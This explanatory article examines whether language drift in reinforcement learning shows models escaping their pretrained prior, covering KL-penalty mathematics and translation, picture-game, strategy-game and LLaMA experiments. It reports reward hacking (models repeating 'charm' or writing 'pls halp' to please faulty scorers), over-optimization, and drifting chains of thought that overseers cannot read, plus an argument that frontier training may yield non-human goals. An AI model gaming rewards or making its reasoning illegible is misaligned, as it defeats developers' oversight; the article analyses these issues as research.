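# Does language drift show that reinforcement learning escapes what a model learned in pretraining?

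## What is language drift, and what is the argument from it?

Language drift happens when a language model's text moves away from ordinary human language as the model trains on a task score. The model starts out writing much like people do, because it learned from their text. Training then rewards it for something else, such as winning a game or getting a sum right, and its sentences become repetitive or clipped, or it starts using familiar words with unfamiliar meanings. Researchers described this in the late 2010s in small systems that passed messages to each other, and have since found it in large models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

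Sullivan and Koller (2026) report a mild case in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They trained one copy of a small Meta model on worked solutions to grade-school math problems and another copy with a reward for correct answers. In one problem, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges 100 dollars less a 30 percent discount. The first copy wrote "So the cost is", while the second wrote "The total cost of the dog after the discount is". Both correctly answered 70 dollars. But John pays nothing for the dog in this problem, so "cost of the dog" in the second copy's text has come to mean the price of the grooming.

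That is semantic drift, in which words keep their form but change what they refer to. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) reports a starker example from a translation game, where "punk" came to mean "child". Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes the two. One of its picture-describing models, with no constraint to keep it close to English, produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. The paper also identifies a subtler kind, pragmatic drift, in which a sentence stays fluent and true but the trained speaker and listener interpret it in a way only they share. For example, one speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when both pictures showed Mike in a hat, and the listener still picked the right one.

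A model's wording might drift simply because nothing in training kept it from changing, even if the new language is no better at anything. Participants in the discussion around *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post on odd-looking model reasoning, distinguish drift from the invention of a compressed, more efficient code.

Drift matters in practice because developers read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing, and they can't do that if nobody can follow the text. Some people also argue that if training on a score can pull a model away from something as ingrained as ordinary English, then enough of that training will pull the strongest models away from human strategies and values too. Others reply that the known cases are small, odd or badly set up.

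### From human text to a reward

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next in an enormous body of mostly human text. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. The pretrained prior is the set of probabilities the model gives to all possible passages after pretraining. It covers what the model would write, or do if it can act, and how often, before anyone rewards it for results.

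Reinforcement learning treats the same model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The model produces a batch of outputs, a scoring procedure assigns each one a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. Sullivan and Koller used the simplest version, which is 1 if the submitted answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Training on checkable outcomes like this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. An outcome reward does not grade the chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, so both versions of the dog problem score 1. The chain of thought still changes during training because the algorithm raises the probability of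 everything in a successful output, including the working. When a model is trained on worked solutions instead, the algorithm compares every token with a written example, so a muddled sentence is penalized even when the answer is right.

### How strong the anchor has to be

Developers can add a term to the objective that holds the policy near the model it started from. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

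$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here x runs over the possible outputs, π₀ is the pretrained prior and π is the policy in training. The sum is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it grows when the policy often produces outputs that are rare under the prior. If a policy always gives one output that had a probability of one in a million under the prior, its divergence is the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8.

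Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the KL divergence from the distribution of human language, averaged over prompts. This can't be calculated, because nobody has that distribution in a usable form. A KL penalty instead keeps a policy close to the model the run started from, so if that model already wrote strangely, the penalty will preserve the strangeness.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out what the penalty does. Without it, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or spreads it over several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it happens even when the reward is a perfect measure of what people want. With the penalty, the quantity to maximize becomes

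$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

that is, the average reward minus β times the distance from the prior. The number β sets the strength of the anchor. The policy that maximizes J is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the new probability is proportional to the prior probability times exp(reward/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Writing the objective in terms of π* turns it into a constant, β log Z, minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions match, so the maximum lies exactly at π*. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian updating: the pretrained model supplies the prior, the reward plays the part of the evidence, and β determines how much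 the evidence weighs.

Suppose one output has a prior probability of one in a million and gets a reward of 1, while every other output gets 0. The formula multiplies the odds of that one output by exp(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | about 3 in a million |
| 0.2 | 148 | about 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | about 2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the output from a rarity to a near certainty. The reason is easiest to see as a price. Committing fully to this output costs 13.8 times β and gains a reward of 1, so the two balance at a β of about 0.072. Above that value the prior mostly wins, and below it the reward does. (Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so scaling up the rewards weakens the anchor just as lowering β would.)

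The penalty also grows slowly as an output becomes less probable, because it depends on the logarithm of the prior probability. An output with a prior probability of one in a trillion is a million times rarer than the one-in-a-million output, yet its balance point is 0.036, only half as high. So a low prior probability alone does not put an output out of reach. Still, at β = 0.05, where the one-in-a-million output has nearly all the probability, the one-in-a-trillion output would have about 0.05%.

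We can treat "an output" here as a family of texts, such as all the solutions that use a certain trick, since any single long text has a prior probability far below one in a million. The arithmetic is the same for a family whose members all earn the same reward.

If two outputs earn equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel and their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. Both versions of the dog problem score 1, so at the optimum, for any β above zero, the plain version keeps whatever advantage over the muddled one it had in the pretrained model. An outcome reward that doesn't score wording is therefore not enough by itself to produce drift at the optimum of a penalized objective. Something else has to contribute. For instance, odd text may lead to right answers more often, or the run may have ended far from its optimum. Without the penalty, the objective no longer preserves the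 prior's relative odds, since every mixture of correct outputs is then equally good.

Real training only approximates the formula. A run learns from the outputs it samples, and an output with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million samples, so a run can easily end before there is an instance to reward. Explicit penalties are one kind of anchor among several. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice they often change little compared with stopping the run once the policy has moved a set KL distance, and that PPO, a standard training algorithm, already restrains each step. Developers can also mix in supervised examples or give a small reward for staying in one language. In every case, whether the prior still affects the outcome depends on how strong the anchor is relative to the reward and the length of the run. Knowing that a model learned from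 human text, or that it went through reinforcement learning, is therefore not enough to tell where it will end up.

### Three things "escaping the prior" can mean

People who say that training escapes the prior may have quite different changes in mind.

One is new wording, which is language drift in the strict sense. It ranges from missing verbs to words with new meanings. For example, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that some terms changed meaning in the reasoning of its o3 model during capability training.

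Another is new strategy, meaning ways of solving a problem that the pretrained model would almost never have produced. In sharpening, by contrast, reinforcement learning makes the pretrained model's existing behavior more frequent. A model that used to find a proof once in fifty attempts and now finds it every time has become far more useful without doing anything new. The difference is a matter of degree. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, and the probabilities alone don't determine when raising a small one stops being sharpening and becomes discovery. A claim that a strategy is "new" should therefore include at least a rough estimate of how rare the strategy was before reinforcement learning.

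The remaining sense concerns goals or values that the model did not inherit from human text. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of what users see. On this view, goals still come from human text, though indirectly. Anthropic contrasts this with the "masked shoggoth" picture, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, in which the underlying model has its own agency and plays the Assistant only as a means to its own ends. Anthropic is confident that the persona account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or that it will still hold under longer and more intensive training after pretraining.

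These changes need not occur together. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and had no training to be harmless or honest, yet Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, judged that its chains of thought looked mostly benign. The reverse is conceivable too. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes a model that thinks broadly well-intentioned thoughts until enough training on very hard objectives teaches it to bend those thoughts to fit the objective. Its chain of thought could still be in good English. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, suspects that recent security incidents involving another company's model were an example.

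### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument from language drift to the frontier (the largest and most heavily trained current systems) goes like this:

1. Models that had learned human language moved away from it when they trained on a task score.
2. The optimization itself caused the movement, by outweighing the pretrained prior or by leaving wording free to wander.
3. The same prior that keeps a model's wording human also keeps its strategies and goals human, and holds them no more firmly.
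4. Frontier training will apply more optimization than the runs in which drift appeared, and its anchors will not grow strong enough to compensate.
5. On some of the tasks in that training, strategies that are improbable under the prior, or goals foreign to human text, will earn more reward than familiar ones.
6. Therefore long training runs at the frontier will escape the prior in strategy and in goals.

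The first premise is an observation that few people dispute. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the same thing constrains a model's wording, strategy and goals. Sullivan and Koller offer some support for this claim when they describe language drift as a special case of novel behavior. However, they hypothesize that drift is a side effect of a model discovering new ways to solve a task. The argument has to infer new strategies from odd wording, which might have other causes.

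In support of the claim about growing optimization, a reader's comment on *The persona selection model* cites *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pretraining. Pachocki makes a related point about goals without relying on language drift, saying that alignment that rests on pretraining data suffers from a "lack of robustness to further optimization pressure".

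The formula shows why the argument needs the premise about reward. In an unanchored run, wording can drift even if no wording receives more reward than another, but a model will move systematically towards a particular improbable strategy only if that strategy receives more reward. The conclusion about goals is harder to establish, because reward acts on what a model does, and many different goals can lead to the same rewarded action. Someone could therefore accept the conclusion about strategies and reject the one about goals.

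Critics have raised four objections to using the drift cases in this way:

- The models were small. Sullivan and Koller's own experiments, for instance, stop at 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model may keep hold of its language under pressure that would dislodge a small one.
- The models had a weak grip on human language at the start, or none. Some of the agents in this literature invented a code from scratch and so had no pretrained prior to escape. In the exchanges around *The unintelligibility is ours*, people who take this line credit legible reasoning to a good starting point and to midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that often uses reasoning text from earlier models.
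- The scores were exploitable. A model that earns its reward from an automatic judge of sentiment can learn to repeat one token forever, which reveals a hole in the judge and perhaps little else. Sullivan and Koller exclude such cases from their analysis.
- The optimization was extreme. Push any proxy score far enough and the quality it stood for starts to fall, which researchers call over-optimization. As Clymer and colleagues point out, developers who train against a fixed reward model limit the number of steps for exactly this reason, so a run that carries on regardless, with little or no anchor, may be a poor guide to what a competent developer would do.

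## Were the first drifting models too small or too weakly trained to count?

The early experiments on language drift used neural networks that are tiny by today's standards, and most of those networks had been trained on only a narrow slice of human text before reinforcement learning began. The objections about size and weak pretraining therefore have some basis. But the two problems don't always occur together, since a small network can have learned its slice of English well, while a large one can still be a poor fit for the task it is about to train on.

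One well-known experiment, by Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), doesn't bear on the question because its agents had no pretraining to escape. They trained a group of agents to reach goals and let them send each other abstract symbols. According to Sullivan and Koller, the agents were simple recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one step at a time) that started from scratch, and the reward for reaching goals was enough to make them invent a code that combined symbols somewhat as languages combine words. This is evidence that reward can create a language, but not that it can displace one learned in pretraining.

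Lazaridou and colleagues included a speaker of this kind for comparison. It started from scratch with 100 symbols and sent ten per message to a listener that had to pick one of two pictures. On the harder pairs, the listener trained with it was right 98 percent of the time. People who received the same messages were right half the time, no better than guessing.

### Two translators and a sentence of English

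The translation game of Lee and colleagues, the source of the "punk" example, became the standard test for models that do start with a human language. One network translates a French sentence into English, and a second network, which sees only the English, translates it into German. The pair succeeds if the German is right, and the basic game doesn't reward good English. The data set consists of captions for 30,000 photographs and has a human English caption for each French one, so the researchers could check at any point how far the message had moved from English.

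Each network had a single recurrent layer of 256 units. Both first learned to translate using TED talks and then trained on the captions, so the style of the new sentences was partly unfamiliar. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence. The second network learned by ordinary supervised training on the German, which let it adapt to whatever the first one wrote. Lee and colleagues also capped each English message at the length of its French source, because the first network otherwise tended to repeat one token over and over.

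They scored both languages in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the word sequences in a translation overlap with a human reference. German rose from 16.30 to 24.51 over training, while English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The word "man" is missing, but the second network still produced the German word for it. The first network also used "punk" in 15 of the 35 development captions where the human English had "child", although no training text linked the word to children.

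Most of the gain in German did not require drift. When the researchers froze the first network and trained only the second, the German score rose to 22.37, about three quarters of the full improvement. They also tried two extra rewards as anchors, one for messages that a separate language model scored as probable English and one for messages that matched the photograph. With both rewards and the language model trained on the most text, English ended at 24.75 and German at 28.08, both higher than without the anchors. Part of that gain may come from extra information the anchors brought in, including captions from other data sets. Still, if the garbled English had been a better code, holding the network to real English should have lowered the German score. The score rose instead, so the drift looks more like deterioration than improvement.

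Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, trained networks of the same size on the same game with a different method, which passes an approximate gradient from the second network back through the words to the first. The BLEU score for German rose from 15.68 to 27.11, and the score for English fell from 29.39 to 14.5. (These figures come from the paper's summary table, but its main text gives the loss in English as 10.2 points.) Twenty-two people also compared pairs of English sentences. Judging the English alone, they preferred the drifted model's sentence to the original model's only 16 percent of the time, so the metric alone does not explain the fall in BLEU.

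Their remedy, seeded iterated learning, works in cycles:

1. Copy the current model, the "student", to make a "teacher".
2. Train the teacher on the task for a while. In the translation game this took 4,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher write out a set of translations.
4. Train the student to imitate them, but only briefly (200 steps), and start again with the new student.

Brief imitation is meant to pass on what is regular in the teacher's language and lose the odd inventions. The English score finished at 29.4, where it had started, and the German score reached 28.29, higher than without the remedy. Lu and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, mixing the original supervised translation data into the training. With a weight of 0.1 on that data, English still fell to 19.16. A weight of 1 kept English at 29.73 and German at 27.35, and a weight of 5 raised English a little further but lowered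 German to 24.64. Whether the same small network drifted, and how badly, therefore depended on that weight.

### Describing pictures to a listener

The picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues has a similar structure. The speaker describes a target picture, and the listener chooses between the target and a distractor. Both get +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The speaker's language component was one recurrent layer with a vocabulary of 2,685 words. It learned to write captions from 10,000 cartoon scenes with about six captions each. This is very little pretraining by modern standards, though it covered exactly the kind of scene used in the game.

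The researchers then trained the captioning model on the game's reward, with and without a KL penalty for diverging from the original captioner. They measured structural drift as the log-probability of a message under a separate language model, and had people play the listener on the harder pairs.

| Speaker | Log-probability of message | Trained listener correct | Human listener correct |
|---|---|---|---|
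| Captioner, no task reward | −8.63 | 77% | 78% |
| Task reward, no KL penalty | −442.00 | 82% | 62% |
| Task reward, KL penalty | −11.75 | 79% | 69% |

The −442 is partly due to length, because it sums the log-probabilities of all the words and this speaker repeated itself. But even spread over 25 words, the length of the longest caption in the data, it gives each word a typical probability of about one in 48 million. The KL penalty removed nearly all of this improbability, but people still understood the speaker trained with it less well than the captioner that had never trained on the game.

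Another design did better than all three. The researchers froze the captioner, drew 20 candidate captions from it, and used the reward only to learn which one to send. People chose correctly 86 percent of the time with the best version of this speaker. Reward could therefore improve communication substantially without changing the language model.

A further test used captions written by people, so the words could not drift. When only the component that chose among captions learned from the reward, people scored slightly higher than the trained listener (92 percent against 88). When the networks that process the pictures could also change, in both speaker and listener, the trained listener scored higher than people (96 percent against 88). The private understanding between speaker and listener grew as more of the system could change.

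In both games, the receiver learned alongside the sender. This makes drift easier, because a strange message still works if the receiver has adjusted to it. Lazaridou and colleagues found that people understood a speaker better when its listener had stayed fixed during training (75 percent instead of 69 for the KL-penalized version). A reasoning model has the same opportunity to adjust to its own odd usage, because it both writes its chain of thought and reads it back, and training changes the whole network. The old experiments are therefore not a special case in this respect.

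### Did weak pretraining cause the drift?

The most direct support for the objection is in an appendix to the paper on seeded iterated learning. Before the translation game, Lu and colleagues tried a toy game in which a sender names the five properties of an object, each with five possible values, and a receiver reconstructs the object. They pretrained the networks on the correct names for ten of the 3,125 possible objects. The resulting sender used the right word about 65 percent of the time, and its language then drifted. They chose so few examples because, with any more, the networks solved the game in the correct language, which made the set-up useless for studying drift.

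Taken alone, this seems to count against the argument from drift, since the researchers had to weaken the pretraining to get the effect. But the correct language in this game is also a perfect solution, so networks that know it already earn nearly all the available reward, and training has little left to change. They may have resisted drift because they were succeeding at the task, rather than because they had learned the language firmly. A harder task would distinguish between these explanations.

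*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) proves a stronger result about an even smaller game. An "instructor" sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An "executor" reads the message and presses a button. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, with red correct for one shape and blue for the other. Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor sends the message that literally fits the shape, and θ_E the probability that the executor presses the button the message names. The two players earn full reward either when both probabilities are 1 and the words keep their meaning, or when both are 0 and "push red" comes to mean blue.

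Training on the reward moves the two numbers at these rates:

$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt}=\theta_E-\tfrac{1}{2},\qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt}=\theta_I-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

If we add the two equations, we find that θ_I + θ_E − 1 changes at a rate equal to its own value. If it starts above zero it grows, and if it starts below zero it falls until the meanings have swapped. Suppose the executor starts at 0.7 and the instructor at 0.2. Then θ_I + θ_E is 0.9, and the executor ends up pressing blue for "push red" every time, even though it started out fairly competent. If the instructor starts at 0.4 instead, the sum is 1.1 and the words keep their meaning.

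So in this game better pretraining prevents drift entirely, if both sides have enough of it. This result holds only because the two codes earn the same reward, so it doesn't apply when a new usage earns more than the old one. The same paper reports what may be such a case in a larger game.

Lu and colleagues also found evidence that a weak starting point does not explain the drift. They ran seeded iterated learning for 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, then switched to plain task training. By then the model was better at the task than the pretrained one and had kept its English. Its English score still began to drop sharply while its task score kept improving, and the researchers concluded that drift was not "a result of some unstable initialization point". That conclusion is fair for these models, but they were still one-layer networks, and an improved small model is not the same starting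 point as one that has learned from vastly more text.

*Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, a 2022 workshop paper by Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, reran the translation game and argued that earlier work had overstated the problem. Its networks were again recurrent, but better pretrained. On a test set of TED talks, French to English scored 38.5, compared with 34.1 for Lee and colleagues. With plain task reward and no anchor, English on the captions fell 2.6 points, from 32.6 to 30.0, while German rose from 18.0 to 30.3. The two earlier papers had reported a loss in English of nearly 15 points.

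Noukhovitch and colleagues put more weight on how they tuned training than on better pretraining when explaining this result. The earlier teams ran every method for the same number of updates, and the English kept getting worse after the German score had levelled off. The newer study chose learning rates so that each method reached its best combined score at about the end of the run. It also changed the order of two text-processing steps, the method of reducing noise in the reward signal, and the scoring software, so its BLEU figures are not strictly comparable with the older ones. Nobody has separated the effects of better pretraining, less training after the German score levelled off, and these smaller changes.

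The rerun had two other surprising results. First, seeded iterated learning did not work. Even after the team had worked with its inventors for months, the English score fell by 4.9 points, more than with no remedy. Second, the network that reads English hardly drifted. When it was given real English captions instead of the first network's messages, it translated them as well as the best alternatives did. It had learned to read the drifted English without forgetting ordinary English. Odd output therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system has lost what it knew about human language.

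### Several tasks and one vocabulary

Jacob and colleagues were mainly interested in preventing drift by training on several tasks at once. In the two-button game, they added a second reward function that reverses which button goes with which shape. Each task has its own instructor, but the two instructors share one executor, so a private code that suits one task interferes with the other. If both instructors start out using the words in the same way, their effects on the executor cancel at first. If the executor starts with even a slight bias toward the literal meaning (θ_E above one half), each instructor then learns to use the words literally for its own task, which in turn strengthens the executor's literal reading. The words then keep their meanings wherever the instructors started, so a slight literal bias in the executor is enough, and the instructors and executor don't both need good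 pretraining.

One test used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies and attack a base. An instructor network picks one of 500 common commands written by people, and an executor network controls the units. Both networks first learned from 5,392 games between humans and rule-based opponents, then trained with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for not winning. Because the commands are fixed sentences, their grammar can't decay, so any drift has to be in what the words mean.

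The pretrained pair won 30.3 percent of its games against a set of scripted opponents. Reinforcement learning on one version of the game raised this to 65.7 percent, and training on three versions with different unit strengths raised it to 76.5 percent. To measure drift, the researchers paired each trained executor with the original instructor, which still used commands the way people had.

| Executor trained on | With its own instructor | With the original instructor | With the original instructor, after three times the training |
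|---|---|---|---|
| One version of the game | 65.7% | 48.4% | 59.2% |
| Three versions | 76.5% | 60.7% | 67.2% |

The multitask executor, which trained on three versions, had more training games in total, but that doesn't explain its advantage, since the single-task executor reached only 59.2 percent when its training on one version was tripled. The researchers also counted how often each executor built a different unit from the one in the command. The probabilities of building a wrong unit, summed over the unit types, were 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one, so the extra tasks reduced semantic drift by about a third.

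Some words drifted more than others, and "swordman" in particular tended to produce spearmen. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this is because spearmen are slightly stronger in the game, so an executor that built spearmen instead won more often. If they are right, the reward favored a particular new meaning for the word, and better pretraining would have slowed the drift without removing its cause.

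Frontier developers train one model on many tasks, so their training is closer to the multitask condition than to the early experiments. This is a reason to expect less severe drift than in the old translation game. But the protection comes from tasks that place different demands on the model's language. If most tasks reward the same shorthand, adding more of them would not prevent drift.

### From one recurrent layer to 7 billion parameters

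*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) covers the widest range of model sizes in this line of work. Elastic Reset, another remedy for drift, keeps a running average of the model's parameters during training. It periodically resets the model to that average, and the average to the pretrained model. Each reset returns the model to near its starting point but keeps a separate component that has learned to predict reward, so the model quickly recovers its task score.

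For the translation game they replaced the recurrent networks with six-layer Transformers, the design behind current language models. This makes it possible to line up the unanchored runs:

| Unanchored run | Network | Pretraining score (French to English, TED talks) | English on captions | German on captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One recurrent layer | 34.1 | 27.2 → 12.4 | 16.3 → 24.5 |
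| Lu and colleagues | One recurrent layer | 32.2 | 29.4 → 14.5 | 15.7 → 27.1 |
| Lu and colleagues, message length capped | One recurrent layer | 32.2 | 29.4 → 23.4 | 15.7 → 26.9 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2022 | Recurrent | 38.5 | 32.6 → 30.0 | 18.0 → 30.3 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2023 | Six-layer Transformer | 43.9 | 36.2 → 29.6 | 23.8 → 33.2 |

The Transformer in the bottom row lost 6.6 points in English, two and a half times as much as the weaker recurrent network in the row above. If size and good pretraining protected a model, the Transformer should have lost the least. The two runs aren't fully comparable, because the Transformer ran for 50,000 updates rather than 40,000 and had its own settings. The top three rows are also evidence against the size objection. All three use networks of the same size, and the two with capped messages had similar pretraining scores, but those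 two still lost 14.8 and 6.0 points. The training method and the limit on message length made more difference than anything about the model.

Remedies for drift worked on the Transformer as they had on the smaller networks. With Elastic Reset, the English score ended at 36.3, as good as at the start, and the German score ended at 32.9, slightly below the 33.2 reached without anchoring.

The next experiment in the same paper used a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained to complete film reviews as positively as possible. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and policies trained in this set-up are known to collapse into repetition. The largest experiment used LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, on technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The reward came from a second model trained to predict which of two answers got more votes from users. Both experiments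 used PPO with a KL penalty as the baseline.

The researchers measured drift in these runs by perplexity on human text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step. Perplexity rose from 32.45 to 33.45 in GPT-2, or about 3 percent, and from 4.43 to 4.62 in LLaMA, or about 4 percent. LLaMA also became worse at programming, solving 11.0 percent of the hand-written coding problems in HumanEval at the first attempt before the training and 7.8 percent afterwards. When trained with Elastic Reset, it still solved 11.0 percent and earned a higher reward.

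A model about 60 times larger than GPT-2 thus moved by a similarly small proportion. This is weak evidence against the view that drift vanishes with size, because the tasks, rewards and anchors all differed, and the LLaMA run adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The measure is also indirect. Perplexity on human text measures how well a model predicts what people write, and a model could do that well while writing strangely itself. The training did reduce coding ability, but that is forgetting a skill rather than language drift in the strict sense.

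### What would make a larger model drift less?

A larger, better pretrained model would drift less only if it started out giving odd phrasing a lower probability, relative to plain phrasing that does the same job. That seems likely, at least for broken grammar. How much this reduces drift depends on β, the strength of the anchor. By the formula in the previous section, if better pretraining makes a garbled phrase 1,000 times rarer relative to the plain one, the extra reward it needs to overtake the plain one goes up by 6.9β. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, that increase is 0.69 when β is 0.1, which would stop almost any drift. When β is 0.001, the value in the Elastic Reset run on GPT-2, the increase is 0.007, which would stop very little.

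The extra reward for odd phrasing would also have to stay small as models grow, and none of these experiments measured whether it does. It could shrink because a capable model can do more in plain English, or grow because a capable model may gain more from a dense private shorthand than a small one can.

A larger model might also drift less because it already does well at the task, like the toy networks that had seen enough examples. This is probably true whenever a developer trains a strong model on easy problems. That advantage helps much less at the frontier, where developers look for tasks that the current model fails. The larger model's better start also may not matter much if the developer trains it for many more updates, say ten times as many, with a weaker anchoring penalty.

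The obvious way to test this is to train models that differ only in size, or only in the amount of pretraining, on the same reward with the same anchor, and measure how far their text moves from human language. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, although several did part of it.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) comes close to testing whether model size affects drift. It reports training runs on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using the same automatic graders for each. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the grader, scores on hard medical questions rose from 0.08 to 0.26 for the 1.7B model, from 0.15 to 0.31 for the 4B model and from 0.16 to 0.34 for the 8B model. In runs on legal and financial questions, which had no effective KL penalty, the average answer grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900. The outputs changed, but scores and lengths don't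 measure language drift, since a longer answer can still be in good English.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) examines whether learning to solve some problems makes a model less likely to solve others. It compares two Qwen math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, after the same kind of reinforcement learning, and this happened more in the larger one. When each model got many attempts per problem, the larger model could even score below the smaller one. These results concern lost solutions rather than language, but the larger model kept less of what it could do before, so we should be cautious about assuming that size keeps a model close to what it learned in pretraining.

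*Echo Chamber* (2025) comes closest to testing how pretraining affects drift. It pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of mathematical text and question-answer data, then applied reinforcement learning. The training amplified one style of answer from the pretraining mixture and suppressed the rest. At these sizes, then, reinforcement learning stayed within what the models had learned in pretraining, and a model's final style depended on the mixture. The same design would work for drift if someone added a measure of distance from human text. Sullivan and Koller trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with the same reward, and two drifted while one did not. This suggests that such a study would find large differences even among models of the same size.

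## Was the drift caused by faulty scores or extreme optimization?

Model size explains little of the drift in these experiments, so the more likely causes are the scores the models trained on and the amount of training. Critics tend to treat the two as one explanation, in which a model finds a flaw in a bad score and the researchers keep training it long after a sensible developer would have stopped.

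But a score can let language drift in two ways. It can be faulty and reward odd text more than the plain text its designers wanted, or it can be unaffected by wording, so odd text isn't penalized. Developers have a strong reason to repair a faulty score, because the fault makes their product worse. A score that is unaffected by wording may measure exactly what they care about, such as whether an answer is correct, and still let the language drift.

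### Scores that reward odd text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the clearest example of a faulty score. They trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books with 24 tokens of cheerful text. In one test, the reward was the log-odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. With no KL penalty, the model wrote the same continuation for every prompt in the paper's samples, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". These continuations had an average score of +8, which corresponds to a 99.97 percent probability of being positive under the classifier.

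The identical replies are an instance of the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues derived in their paper on Bayesian inference. Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied output, but the model then wrote more varied gibberish that scored just as well. This makes sense because an entropy bonus is a KL penalty with the pretrained model replaced by a uniform distribution over all strings, so it keeps the output varied but contains no information about English.

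A reward learned from people's judgments can fail in the same way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI paper from 2020, trained summarizers against a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two texts people will prefer, using KL penalties of different strengths. Light training improved the summaries. With more training people liked them less, and eventually a higher predicted score went with a lower human rating. One heavily trained summarizer began its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Most of its summaries end in some version of "pls halp". They still convey the rough gist of each post, so the grammar and spelling suffered much more than the content.

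Some faulty scores produce normal-looking English, so we can't infer from fluent text that the score was sound. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), a model trained without a KL limit to write positive film reviews produced fluent but nearly useless text because it learned to use stock phrases such as "worth watching" whatever the context.

### How much of the movement did the reward need?

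The best-known case of repeated tokens is less about a faulty score than it first appears. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) trained the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on rewards of either 0 or 1. One reward was 1 whenever a classifier labeled the text positive. Without a KL penalty, the model learned to repeat "charm", and one such text appeared 87 times in 10,000 samples. Sullivan and Koller set this case aside as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what its designers intended.

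Another reward was 1 for any text containing at least one word from a list of science terms. The unpenalized model filled whole passages with "data of data of data", even though one listed word was enough.

With a reward of this kind, we can calculate how far the model had to move to succeed every time. The nearest policy that always succeeds is the original model with its failures removed, and its KL divergence from the original is minus the logarithm of the original success rate. The table compares this minimum with how far the model actually moved, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

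| Reward of 1 for | Original success rate | Smallest distance for full success | Without penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 17% | 1.8 | 100% at 80 nats | 98% at 6.0 nats |
| Negative sentiment | 13% | 2.0 | 100% at 70 nats | 95% at 6.0 nats |
| A science word | 6% | 2.8 | 100% at 67 nats | 100% at 5.9 nats |
| A politics word | 7% | 2.7 | 100% at 65 nats | 100% at 5.9 nats |

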